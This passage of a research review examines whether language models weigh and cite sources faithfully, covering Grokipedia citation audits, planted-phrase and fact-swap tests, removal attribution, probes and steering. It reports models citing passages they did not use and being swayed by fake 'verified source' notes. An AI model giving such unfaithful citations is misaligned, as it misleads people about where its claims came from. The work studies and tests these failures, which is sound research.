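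An audit of Grokipedia comes closest to using a community's own ranking of sources. In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) collected 883,858 Grokipedia articles within days of the site's launch and compared their citations with those in the Wikipedia articles of the same titles. They sorted the cited websites by the ratings Wikipedia's editors had given them.

| Editors' rating | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
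|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

Most citations in both encyclopedias go to websites that the editors have never rated. Of the citations to websites rated generally reliable or generally unreliable, 81% on Wikipedia and 59% on Grokipedia go to the reliable ones. Grokipedia is further from the editors' priorities by both ways of counting, but neither measures how reliable the unrated websites are.

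The size of the difference also depends on whether citations or articles are counted. The share of citations that go to blacklisted websites is nearly four times as high in Grokipedia as in Wikipedia, while the share of articles with at least one such citation is nine times as high (5.5% against 0.6%). Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources overall, so each article has more chances to include a blacklisted one.

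How an auditor classifies sources can reverse a finding. Triedman and Mantzarlis report that Grokipedia relies more on academic sources than Wikipedia does, with 19 academic websites among its 100 most-cited, compared with two among Wikipedia's. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found that academic sources make up a smaller share of citations in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, both in 1,000 heavily edited articles and in 200 articles on core topics collected in September 2026. The two studies cover different articles and classify sources differently, so both results may be right.

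Triedman and Mantzarlis showed that Grokipedia's citations depart from the norms of Wikipedia's editors. But their comparison doesn't show how Grok, the model behind Grokipedia, weighs sources, because Wikipedia's citations are a poor substitute for the pages Grok had to choose from. Grok may have found more unreliable pages, favoured them, or both.

Grokipedia also shows that citations can omit a source that shaped the text. More than half of its articles carry a notice that they adapt Wikipedia's content, and some others match Wikipedia word for word. The article on an Indian power station has no such notice but reproduces Wikipedia's opening, including the mistake "Commissioned on 1996". Yet only about one in 100,000 Grokipedia citations links to Wikipedia or its sister sites. Someone who audited only the citations would conclude that Wikipedia had almost no influence on Grokipedia.

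### Moving a citation with a few words

To look for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a large model that Cohere trained to give answers with citations. They added a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to a document that did not support the claim, and asked the question again. A model that cites a document for its content should ignore the added phrase.

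When Wallat and colleagues put the phrase in an unrelated document, the model cited that document in 12% of the cases where the phrase reappeared in the answer. The rate was 57% for relevant documents the model had not cited before, and 55% for documents it had already cited for a different statement.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated this test on a smaller model and added a control in which they removed the planted words. The control matters most for documents that the model had already cited. Without the planted words, the model cited these documents 100% of the time, because they had been chosen for being cited. With the planted words, it cited them 79% to 90% of the time, counting a citation anywhere in the new answer, so the high rate alone doesn't show post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 55%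 may also overstate post-rationalisation.

Khan and Bhuyan's main measure avoids the problem. They took four words from the model's answer and added them to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited. They counted a case only if the model then cited that passage for the same claim. The control rate is zero because removing the words restores the original prompt, and the model, which always chose the most probable next word, then repeats its original answer.

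In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

They ran the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and on three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a program rewards the model when its final answer matches a reference. The table gives the percentage of claims for which the citation moved to the altered passage.

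| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the base model's results on Wikipedia-based questions as about one unfaithful citation in seven. That is about right for NQ and HAGRID, but the rate on QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. The rate is much lower on web pages, so a community has good reason to run the test on its own documents.

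No agent improved significantly on the base model, and the only significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 percentage points worse. The experiment could reliably detect differences of about seven points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. It also gave every model the same five passages, whereas the agents had learned to run their own searches, and their citations might be different when they do. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the reward does not depend on whether the model cites the passage it used. For the same reason, a relief network that rewards its model only for correct family counts has no reason to expect faithful citations.

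Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising the model during training whenever a citation follows planted words. That could make citations less sensitive to stray wording, but it would not by itself make them faithful. The model may well have used the article on Ledger to write its first answer, in which case its original citation was faithful. Conversely, a citation that doesn't change may still be post-rationalised. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge a more charitable reading, since the altered passage really does contain the claim's words and the prompt told the model to rely on the passages. The one-in-seven figure is therefore best understood as the share of citations that four words can change.

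### Changing the fact in the documents

A more direct way to find answers that came from memory is to change a fact in the retrieved passages. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages. They replaced it with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, they counted the claim as coming from the passages. If it repeated the original value, which the passages no longer contained, the claim must have come from memory.

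Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims still carried a citation, about the same share as for claims from the passages. The presence of a citation is therefore almost no evidence that the model used the passages.

Auditors often check citations with a separate model trained to judge whether a passage supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues found that such a checker could not tell whether a model had drawn a claim from memory or from the passages. Even when the checker read only the cited passage, it ranked the two kinds of claim correctly 53% of the time for one model, compared with 50% for guessing.

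The measured share depends on the size of the change. For one model, it was 4.6% when the new date differed by two to five years, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A very wrong date probably makes the model reject the passage and fall back on its memory, even if its original answer relied on the passage. Small changes are therefore better for a community's test. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model disputed the altered source but still reported its value.

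When Abbas and colleagues changed the passages but left the old value in the passages' titles, the measured share roughly doubled. So the relief network would also need to change the figure in headlines, captions and file names.

### Attribution by removal

Attribution by removal measures how the answer changes without one of the documents. An experimenter can delete the document and have the model write a new answer. A more sensitive method is to keep the original answer and measure its probability without the document. If deleting a field report lowers the probability of "400 families" from 0.95 to 0.70, the log-odds fall from 2.94 to 0.85, and the report's influence is the difference, 2.1.

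*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this contributive attribution, because it identifies the text that led to a statement. Corroborative attribution identifies text that supports the statement. The two differ when a model misreads a document. If a model reads "40 families per floor" in a field report and answers that 40 families are in the school, the report shaped the answer without supporting it. A citation of that report would not be faithful under Wallat and colleagues' definition, which also requires support, but the report's influence still matters for source weighting.

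Deleting sources one at a time takes a separate run for each. ContextCite instead estimates the influence of many sources from random deletions:

1. Split the retrieved text into sources, such as sentences or whole documents.
2. Delete a random half of them, on average, and compute the log-odds of the original statement.
3. Repeat this, typically 32 times, with a new random selection each time.
4. Find the weights that best predict the results.

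The prediction is a simple sum:

log-odds of the statement ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v is 1 if a source is in the prompt and 0 if not, w is its estimated influence, and b is the log-odds without any sources. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 deletions were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting a few deletions aside to check whether the weights predict their effects.

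These weights differ from the similar-looking source weights in the additive model of evidence because deleting a field report removes both its content and its label. The network still needs a label swap to tell whether the label mattered.

*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) applies this idea to legal reasoning. One of its tests replaces the name of a precedent with the placeholder "Doe v. Roe", leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and measures whether the model chooses a different legal holding. If the choice never changes, the precedent's name had no effect on it, even if the model cites the precedent prominently.

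Later methods also use deletion, but some compare the model's whole range of likely next words with and without a sentence, and others reduce the computation needed for single deletions. *Tokengeist* (2026) extends attribution to long conversations with agents, where an answer can depend on earlier messages that depended on still earlier ones. It found that ContextCite took a lot of computation there, at 64 runs per attribution. A typical conversation also had 77 sentences, more than the number of runs, so many different sets of weights could fit the results. ContextCite can still work with too few runs when only a few sentences matter, but it becomes unreliable when many do.

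Abbas and colleagues found that deleting single passages was a weak way to distinguish claims drawn from the model's memory from those drawn from the passages, ranking them correctly only 54% to 67% of the time. Comparing the model's probabilities for the exact word in dispute with and without all the passages worked better, averaging about 79%. They still considered this too inaccurate to act on, because it detects what the model had memorised, and a model can take a fact from a passage even when it has memorised that fact.

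#### When several documents contain the same fact

Removing one document at a time can hide its influence when another document repeats it. Suppose a field report and a press article both report 400 families, and the model gives that answer a probability of 0.90 if it has at least one of them and 0.10 if it has neither. Deleting either document alone doesn't change the probability, so both seem to have no influence. Deleting both lowers the answer's log-odds by 4.4.

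With enough deletions, ContextCite's method would fit a sum to all four combinations and give each document a weight of 2.2. The total is right, but the weights would be equal even if the model had relied only on the field report whenever both documents were present. With five such documents, each gets a weight of about 0.27 and the total is only 1.4, because random deletion removes all five only once in 32 attempts on average. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name repeated information as a likely cause of failure for their method.

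Shapley values, an idea from game theory, distribute the full total among the documents. They average how much each document adds across every order in which the documents could be added, so the five would get 0.88 each. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses them to divide the value of a summary among its documents. An exact calculation for ten documents requires the model's results for 1,024 combinations, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes this as feasible only for small numbers of documents. Equal shares may be fair for paying publishers, but they don't show which of two matching texts the model relied on.

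Repeated facts are common. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long reports with charts and tables. In one set, 19.5% of the questions relied on a fact that also appeared outside the evidence marked by the benchmark. On those questions, 41% to 56% of the correct answers from four models stayed correct when the researchers hid only the marked evidence, but became wrong when they hid every copy. Someone who hid only the marked evidence would have wrongly concluded that those answers did not depend on the document.

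Hiding all the copies together solves that problem, but as Yuan and colleagues point out, it can't show which copy the model used. To find out, the relief network could change the figure in the press article to 380 and leave the field report at 400. If the model still answers 400, it followed the field report, and a label swap can then test whether it did so because of the label. However, this edit makes the two texts disagree, which may change how the model reads them.

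### Share of citations and share of influence

The sources a model cites most can be the ones that influenced its answer least. In an invented example, the relief model makes five claims about the school and cites field reports for four of them. The field reports support all four, but they list the numbers room by room, while the press articles state the totals. To measure influence, the network deletes all the field reports and records how far the log-odds of each claim fall, then restores the reports and does the same with the press articles.

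| Claim | Cited source | Fall without field reports | Fall without press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of families | Field report | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Road access | Field report | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Water supply | Field report | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Number of patients in the clinic | Field report | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Date of the next delivery | Press | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Total | 4 of 5 are field reports | 2.8 | 9.2 |

Field reports receive 80% of the citations but have only 23% of the measured influence (2.8 out of 12.0). The five citations could all be correct, in which case checking whether each source supports its claim would reveal no problem. Dividing the citation counts by the number of sources of each type in the search results would not help either. If the search had returned equal numbers of field reports and press articles, the citation rate would still be four times as high for field reports.

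The 23% partly reflects how clearly each text states the numbers, so it is not a source weight. It would also be misleading if the field reports and press articles repeated each other, because deleting either group would have little effect. Still, the network could treat it as a warning that the citations overstate the role of its field reports. *ProvenAI* (2026) measures citations and influence separately. One score compares the cited documents with those that should support the answer, and another records whether removing a document changes the answer or its citations.

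Removal can also miss indirect influence. If the model writes "400 families are sheltering in 12 classrooms" and then "That is about 33 per room", the 33 is calculated from the first sentence. ContextCite keeps the first sentence when it scores the second, so the field report may seem to have no influence on the 33. The network should therefore score the claim that introduces a figure, rather than everything calculated from it.

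### How one model decides to cite

The tests so far change what the model reads and examine what it writes. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) looks inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what makes it add a citation. The researchers asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it had used it.

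They then used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal activity from one run into the other. After each copy, they measured how strongly the model favoured opening a citation bracket over ending the sentence with a full stop. A part matters for citing if copying it from the run with the relevant document makes a citation more likely, or if copying it from the other run makes one less likely.

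Many parts of the model worked together to produce the citations. An early layer marked the word "Uganda" where it appeared in the document, and the model carried this information to the same word in the question. Many parts in the middle layers then contributed, and later ones raised the probability of the citation bracket. Disrupting one of the middle parts removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, but no part could reliably produce a citation on its own.

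The point where the model writes the answer was not among the most decisive for its citation. Van Dort and Heuss had expected it to be central, since a faithful citation should depend on using the document to produce that answer. They infer that the model cites a document largely because a name in the question also appears there, through a process that may run alongside the one that produces the answer. A relief model that worked this way might cite a field report simply because it mentions the school named in the question.

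They also changed the citations by strengthening or weakening the parts they had identified. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and had almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. Weakening the relevant parts by 40% removed nine of 13 unwanted citations and slightly reduced accuracy. On harder questions that required several documents, strengthening them by 20% raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

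These experiments make it plausible that training could teach a model to cite more often without much change in how it uses its sources, but they do not show that the two processes are separate. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, and on the harder questions the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64% along with the citations. They studied one fairly small model, mostly with a single short document, and their method identifies the parts involved but not how they connect. They also did not test whether the model cites some sources more readily than others, which the relief network would need to know about its field reports.

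## Does the model represent credibility internally, and does it act on it?

Label swaps, conflict tests and citation audits use the model's written answers. Anyone with a copy of its parameters can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Suppose swaps show that the relief network's model gives field reports no extra weight. The model may never have learned the network's ranking, or it may have learned the ranking but not apply it when sources disagree. Its answers look the same in both cases, but its internal numbers may differ.

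### Activations and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. A token's activations also depend on the tokens before it, so the activations at the end of a prompt can contain information about the whole prompt.

A linear probe turns a text's list of activations into one score by multiplying each number by a fixed coefficient and adding up the results. The simplest way to find the coefficients is to average the activations over credible texts and subtract their average over dubious texts. Suppose each list had only two numbers, which averaged 2 and 1 for credible texts and 0 and 1 for dubious ones. The coefficients would be 2 and 0. A new text with activations of 1.6 and 3 would score 3.2, and one with 0.3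 and 2 would score 0.6. Researchers call the set of coefficients a direction, because the score measures how far a text lies along one line through the space of possible activations.

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Label a set of texts as credible or dubious.
2. Record the model's activations for each text, at a chosen layer and token.
3. Train the probe on one domain, such as reports about shelter.
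4. Test it on another, such as reports about roads.
5. Repeat the training with meaningless control labels and compare the results.

Researchers often rate a probe by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen credible text scores higher than a randomly chosen dubious one. If three credible texts score 3.2, 2.5 and 0.9, and two dubious ones score 1.4 and 0.6, the probe orders five of the six pairs correctly and the AUC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 0 means the probe orders every pair the wrong way round, so the difference is real but the sign is reversed.

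### When a probe reads vocabulary or fame

Credible and dubious texts usually differ in other ways. If the credible ones are field reports and the dubious ones are tabloid articles, a probe could separate them by words such as "household" and "latrine". This explanation is less likely if the probe also works on a second domain with different vocabulary. Fame is harder to rule out. Many trusted sources are also famous, so the probe may respond to how familiar a name is. It would then give a high score to a well-known newspaper that the relief network ranks last.

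In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) gave vision-language models, which read images as well as text, pictures of news articles under the names of eight outlets. Four outlets, including Reuters, were in a high-credibility group, and four, including the *National Enquirer*, were in a low-credibility group. A probe trained to tell the groups apart was right every time at every layer, even the first, where the model has hardly begun to process the page. The probe was therefore probably recognising the outlets' names rather than detecting a representation of credibility.

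Control labels, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019, helped to expose this. Each outlet gets a random label that stays the same across all its articles. Because the labels are unrelated to credibility, a probe can learn them only by memorising each outlet's label. Liao and Cao's probes still averaged 64% accuracy on them, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Liao and Cao therefore trained another probe to predict how strongly the model would call an outlet credible, using seven outlets at a time for training and the eighth for testing. Its predictions improved sharply through the middle layers and were best at layer 19 of 28, where they explained 79% of the variation. This is much better evidence, because memorising names could not help the probe with an outlet it had not been trained on.

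In *Do You Trust Me?*, Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026) tested whether models represent how trustworthy a text seems from the writing itself. They ran 1,400 personal accounts of purchases, which readers had rated for trustworthiness, through three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, one of the small units in a layer that move information between tokens. The best probe in each model classified 66.5% of the test accounts correctly in Llama, 61.8% in Qwen and 66.9% in Mistral. Fine-tuning the models on the ratings improved the probes at some layers but did not change where the signal was strongest.

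The signal is probably real, but these figures overstate it. Llama has 1,024 attention heads, and the test set contained only 280 accounts. If both classes were equally common and every probe guessed independently, the best of 1,024 probes would get about 60% right. The trustworthiness probe may also have partly picked up the tone of the writing, since probes for fairness, certainty and joy worked well on the same activations. Yeo and colleagues did not test the probes on another kind of text, or alter the activations to see whether the models' judgements changed.

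### Four sources that disagree

Pradhan and Goley examined both behaviour and activations. In each trial, the model reads a workplace message thread in which four sources give figures: a senior colleague, an outside institution, an internal analyst and a third party such as a customer. It then settles on one figure. The three domains are customer retention, return on advertising and disease prevalence. The analyst's message comes in six forms, shown here for disease prevalence.

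| Form | What the analyst's message contains |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | An estimate of prevalence |
| Sound method, no statistics | The estimate and a description of a model combining wastewater samples with clinical records |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with an interval and a correlation of 0.71 |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, but with a correlation of 0.97 |
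| Unsuitable method, no statistics | The estimate and technical terms from a kind of analysis that does not fit the task |
| Unsuitable method, with statistics | The same, with a test result |

In the retention scenario, the impossible statistic is a confidence interval far too narrow for 2,400 customers. In the advertising scenario, it is a p-value of 0.00003, but the experiment has only 3,432 possible arrangements, so its p-value can't be below about 0.0003. The correlation of 0.97 seems implausible rather than impossible. Pradhan and Goley put the limit for such noisy measurements at about 0.75, but they also mention published values of up to 0.87.

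They also varied which sources agreed with each other, which disclosed a conflict of interest, and whether the senior colleague's message signalled seniority. This gave 2,304 combinations per domain and more than a million trials in total. As a formula, their index of how far the model followed the analyst is:

index = (estimate − consensus) / (source's value − consensus)

If the other sources average 82%, the analyst says 49% and the model answers 60%, the index is (60 − 82)/(49 − 82) = 0.67. The model's answer is therefore two thirds of the way from the other sources' average to the analyst's estimate.

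When no other source agreed with the analyst, adding a sound method and valid statistics to the bare claim raised the index by 0.445 on average. Impossible statistics had almost as much influence as valid ones.

| Model | Index with valid statistics | Index with impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
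| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 |

Much of each index comes from the description of the method, which is the same in both columns. Pradhan and Goley therefore measured how much each kind of statistics raised the index above what the method alone gave, and found that impossible statistics added about 74% as much as valid ones. For example, if the method alone gave an index of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.50, impossible ones would raise it to about 0.47. Unsuitable methods had hardly more influence than a bare claim.

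The models sometimes fail to discount the impossible statistics even though they can recognise them. When they reviewed the analyst's claim alone, all six named the fault in the narrow interval at least 95% of the time. Five named the excessive correlation at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. None named the fault in the p-value more than 23% of the time. The models mostly couldn't detect this last error, so the advertising results don't show that they ignored an error they could detect.

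A system prompt that listed the exact checks to make reduced the influence of impossible statistics in some models. Opus's index fell by 0.39 with impossible statistics and by 0.18 with valid ones. Pradhan and Goley call this kind of result blanket scepticism. That label seems too harsh for GPT-5.4, whose index fell by 0.22 with impossible statistics and by 0.04 with valid ones.

Information about the people in the thread had little effect. On average, disclosing conflicts of interest changed the index by 0.018, and signalling the colleague's seniority made no difference. This matters for the relief network because its field reports are often short. Even if its model favours the field label when two texts are matched, a press article with a paragraph on survey methods might still outweigh a two-line message from a volunteer.

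### Which properties the probes found

Pradhan and Goley trained two kinds of probe on the activations of Qwen and OLMo at the last prompt token. One separated sound methods from unsuitable ones, and the other valid statistics from impossible ones. They trained each probe on one domain, tested it on another, and averaged the AUC over all six combinations.

| Probe | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Sound or unsuitable method | 0.83 | 0.92 |
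| Valid or impossible statistics | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The results come from layer 8, chosen because the method probe transferred best there. That choice favours the method probe, but the statistics probe did not exceed 0.60 at any of the 64 layers. A nonlinear probe did no better. Both models therefore seem to have a representation of methodological language that transfers across domains, but no comparable representation of whether the numbers are possible.

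The method probe could still have been using something simpler, so Pradhan and Goley tested three alternatives:

- **Length.** Messages with unsuitable methods were shorter, and length alone separated the two kinds with an AUC of 0.81 when training and testing covered the same domains. Removing the direction that tracked length from OLMo's activations lowered the method probe's AUC from 0.92 to 0.79.
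- **Shared words.** The descriptions of unsuitable methods in any two domains had at most 17% of their words in common.
- **Density of technical terms.** Sound methods came with fewer technical terms than unsuitable ones in two domains but with more in the third. A classifier that counted them got an average AUC of 0.33 across domains, worse than guessing. With density removed, the method probe still reached 0.93 in Qwen and 0.89 in OLMo.

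Length therefore explains some, but not most, of the result. Pradhan and Goley accept that the probe may be detecting whether a method suits the task, which is narrower than credibility.

Their claim about numbers is less well supported. They report that models encode whether a statistic is valid when they read a claim alone, and that this signal disappears when several sources are present. On single claims, the probes separated valid from impossible statistics across domains with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. But these scores count a perfectly reversed order as a success. The probe trained on disease prevalence had an AUC of 0 on customer retention, so it rated every impossible interval as more valid than every valid one. The models may encode each kind of error separately, with no general signal that a number is impossible.

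### Causal tracing

A probe can show that activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. Causal tracing, a relative of the activation patching that van Dort and Heuss applied to citations, tests whether particular words affect the answer and at which layers:

1. Run the model on the thread and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the analyst's description and statistics, which changes the estimate.
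3. Keep the noise, but restore the saved activations for some of the tokens at one layer.
4. Measure how much of the original estimate returns.

recovery = (restored − noisy) / (original − noisy)

Pradhan and Goley used the average of the possible first digits, weighted by the probability that the model would write each one. If this average is 5.5 in the original run, 7.5 with noise and 6.0 after restoration, the recovery is (6.0 − 7.5)/(5.5 − 7.5) = 0.75.

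In Qwen, restoring the analyst's description had the most effect in the lower layers, while restoring the position where the model begins its answer had the most effect in the upper layers. The shift occurred at roughly layers 46 to 52. The results were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics, which matches the model's behaviour. The description mattered a lot when the analyst was alone and hardly at all when most of the other sources agreed with the analyst.

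The tracing adds evidence that the words the analyst uses to present a claim affect the estimate. But noise destroys everything those words convey, including their subject and tone, so the tracing can't show that the direction found by the method probe causes the effect. Pradhan and Goley also made the model write its estimate without reasoning first. Its behaviour followed a similar pattern with reasoning switched on, but the internal process may differ.

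### Adding and removing a direction

To test the direction itself, researchers change the activations along it and see whether the answer changes. Adding a multiple of the direction is called steering. They can also remove it:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction scaled to length 1, and h · v is the score a probe with coefficients v would give. Removing the direction sets this score to zero and leaves the components of h at right angles to v unchanged.

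Kumar and Chopra (2026) studied deference to sources in *Authority Bias in Language Models*. They asked models trivia questions and added a note that a "verified source" supported a wrong answer. In seven of eight models, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that were right without it. For five open models, they also computed a direction from the difference between activations with and without such notes, then removed that direction.

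| Model | Followed the wrong source before | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59.9% | 44.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 82.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 58.7% | 55.8% |

In the first four models, adding the direction to prompts without a note also changed between 16% and 59% of correct answers to the wrong one. A direction computed from shuffled labels had no such effect.

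In Gemma-4, the direction tracked whether a note endorsed an answer, but neither adding nor removing it reliably changed the model's answer. A property can be readable from the activations without affecting the answer, because activations contain far more information than any one answer needs. Activations may encode that a text is a field report, just as they encode that it is in English, and later layers may use neither fact when the model chooses between answering 400 and 250 families.

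However, failed steering does not prove that the model ignores the property, because the model may use it in a form that a single direction does not capture. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) reports a case where steering had too little effect even at a place in the model known to influence the answer. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that steering works much better for some behaviours than for others and can even be counterproductive.

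Kumar and Chopra's direction also mixes the presence of an endorsement with the authority of the source, because it comes from comparing prompts with and without a note. A stricter experiment held the claim fixed and attributed it either to a verified expert source or to the user. Three models leaned towards the wrong answer more when the expert gave it, by 20 to 50 percentage points. Shifting the activations from the pattern for "source" towards the pattern for "user" closed 55% to 61% of that gap without changing the prompt. This is close to swapping the label inside the model, and it is good evidence that these models use a representation of who is speaking.

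The experiments did not check whether the altered models still learned from sources that were right. The relief network would need to check this, because a model that ignores every source would also resist the wrong ones.

### Assumptions borrowed from truth probes

Many researchers have trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) identifies three flawed assumptions in this research, and research on credibility probes could easily make the same ones.

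A probe trained only on true and false statements places truth and falsehood at opposite ends of a single line. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested such probes on statements about things that do not exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," and the probes often confidently classified them as true or false. Similarly, a probe trained on the relief network's most and least trusted sources would give a score to an agency nobody in the network had heard of. The probe needs a third class for unrated sources.

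Probing also assumes that the researcher's labels match what the model has learned. A fact that the researcher labels as true may never have appeared in the model's training data. If a probe then fails, the model may not have learned the fact, or the probe may be badly chosen. Similarly, a probe's failure to recover the network's ranks doesn't prove that the model never learned them.

The last assumption is that the information is present at the final token. A source label often comes at the start of a passage, and the model may not carry information about it to the end. Researchers should record activations at the label and at several later points.

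Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a three-class probe that examines every token. Across 16 models, it transferred to new subjects better than the older probes did. They also steered the models along each probe's direction and compared the effect on the correct word with the effect on a random word of the same length, because steering can make many words more likely at once. Steering along one older probe's direction affected the correct word almost as strongly as steering along theirs (0.41 against 0.44 on a standardised scale), although the older probe transferred poorly. So a direction that changes a model's answers may still be a poor measure of the property it is named after. These tests used short, simple statements and models with at most about 14 billion parameters, so larger models may differ.

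### Probing for a community's ranking

Suppose the relief network has ranked 30 sources. A test of whether its model represents that ranking, and acts on it, could go as follows:

1. Put every source's label on the same 50 neutral texts, so that the content gives nothing away, and record the activations.
2. Train a probe to predict the network's ranks from 24 of the sources.
3. Score the six held-out sources and compare their order with the network's, using Kendall's tau.
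4. Repeat with the ranks shuffled, with fame in place of the ranks, and with the model as it was before the network trained it.
5. Give the model conflicts between held-out sources, and shift the activations at one source's label along the direction.

With only six sources, a high tau could occur by chance, so the network should repeat the test until every source has been held out once. Holding out a source excludes it only from the probe's training. If the model has never encountered a source and the label reveals nothing about it, the model's activations cannot contain that source's rank.

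The comparisons in the fourth step test whether the probe has learned more than the sources' general reputation. It may not have if it recovers the ranking as well from the untrained model as from the trained one, or if fame predicts the ranking as well as the probe does.

In the last step, raising the activations at a volunteer's label should make the model follow the volunteer more often, and lowering them should have the opposite effect. Larger shifts should generally have larger effects, while a shift of the same length in a random direction should have very little. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) contains a similar result for the choice between two documents, not for credibility. Without steering, a Qwen model followed the second document in 51.5% of cases. Steering raised this to 74.7% or lowered it to 32.2%, while a random direction left it between 51.0% and 52.3%.

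Researchers should test the direction on different cases from those they used to find it. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) derives an authority direction from prompts in which the text and the model's memory agree, then tests it on prompts in which they conflict. The direction therefore can't simply encode whether the model followed the text or its memory in a conflict.

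The network can also combine the intervention with its label swaps. If the field label outweighs the press label by 0.90 in log-odds, and removing the direction reduces this gap to 0.30, the direction accounts for about two thirds of the gap. Preferences unrelated to the source, such as a preference for whichever text comes first, should stay about the same. If they shrink too, the intervention has probably disrupted the model more generally.

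Liao and Cao come closest to carrying out this test. After finding their credibility signal with held-out outlets, they copied activations between pages that differed only in the outlet's name, and located the effect on the model's verdict at layers 19 to 21. They then steered the model to treat respected outlets as less credible. When the articles' evidence conflicted with the outlets' reputations, this reduced the gap between respected and less respected outlets by 41%. Steering along the same direction also affected seven outlets not used to find it, at 61% of the original strength.

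Their study still differs from the network's test in several ways. The probe predicted the model's own credibility scores rather than ranks supplied by a community. The steering direction came from a different method, a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many separate features. The outcome was a yes-or-no answer about whether the outlet was credible, which is closer to professed trust than to a choice between conflicting claims. This may explain why a one-sentence instruction to ignore the outlet reduced the gap by 89%, while a similar instruction in Khan and colleagues' experiment hardly changed which articles the models chose.

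A brief search of preprints found no study that trains a probe on a community's own ranking of sources, tests it on held-out sources, and checks whether changing the activations changes the answers. Each step has precedents, but it is not known whether a model would represent a ranking it learned from a community as a single direction in its activations. A priority such as "field reports first on shelter, no preference on the weather" might need a different direction for each subject.

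## Did the training produce the weighting?

Suppose the relief network has fine-tuned its model, and the model now favours field reports over press articles in 71% of label swaps on shelter numbers, up from 57% before fine-tuning. The baseline shows that the model did not already favour field reports this strongly, so something about the training changed its choices.

The training may still have left the source weight unchanged, because other tendencies of the model also affect the result of a swap. Ahdritz and Kleiman, for example, found that Llama models trust earlier sources much more than later ones. Suppose that in the untrained model the field label adds 0.9 to a text's log-odds compared with the press label, and first place in the prompt adds 2.5. The field report then wins 97% of the time when it comes first and 17% when it comes second, which averages 57%. If the training removes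 only the preference for the first text, the average rises to 71%, but the log-odds averaged over the two positions remain 0.9.

Even a real change in weight could have a cause other than the network's ranking. For instance, the training texts might describe how carefully field staff count, and the model might have learned its preference from those passages. The network has to train more than one model to find out what caused the change.

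### Comparison models

A comparison model starts from the same base model and goes through the same training, with the same texts and the same number of examples. Only the pairing of sources with preferred answers differs. Three versions are useful:

- **Balanced.** Each source accompanies the preferred answer half the time, so the source carries no information.
- **Reversed.** The network's ranking is upside down.
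- **Shuffled.** The sources have a random ranking, which stays the same throughout the training data.

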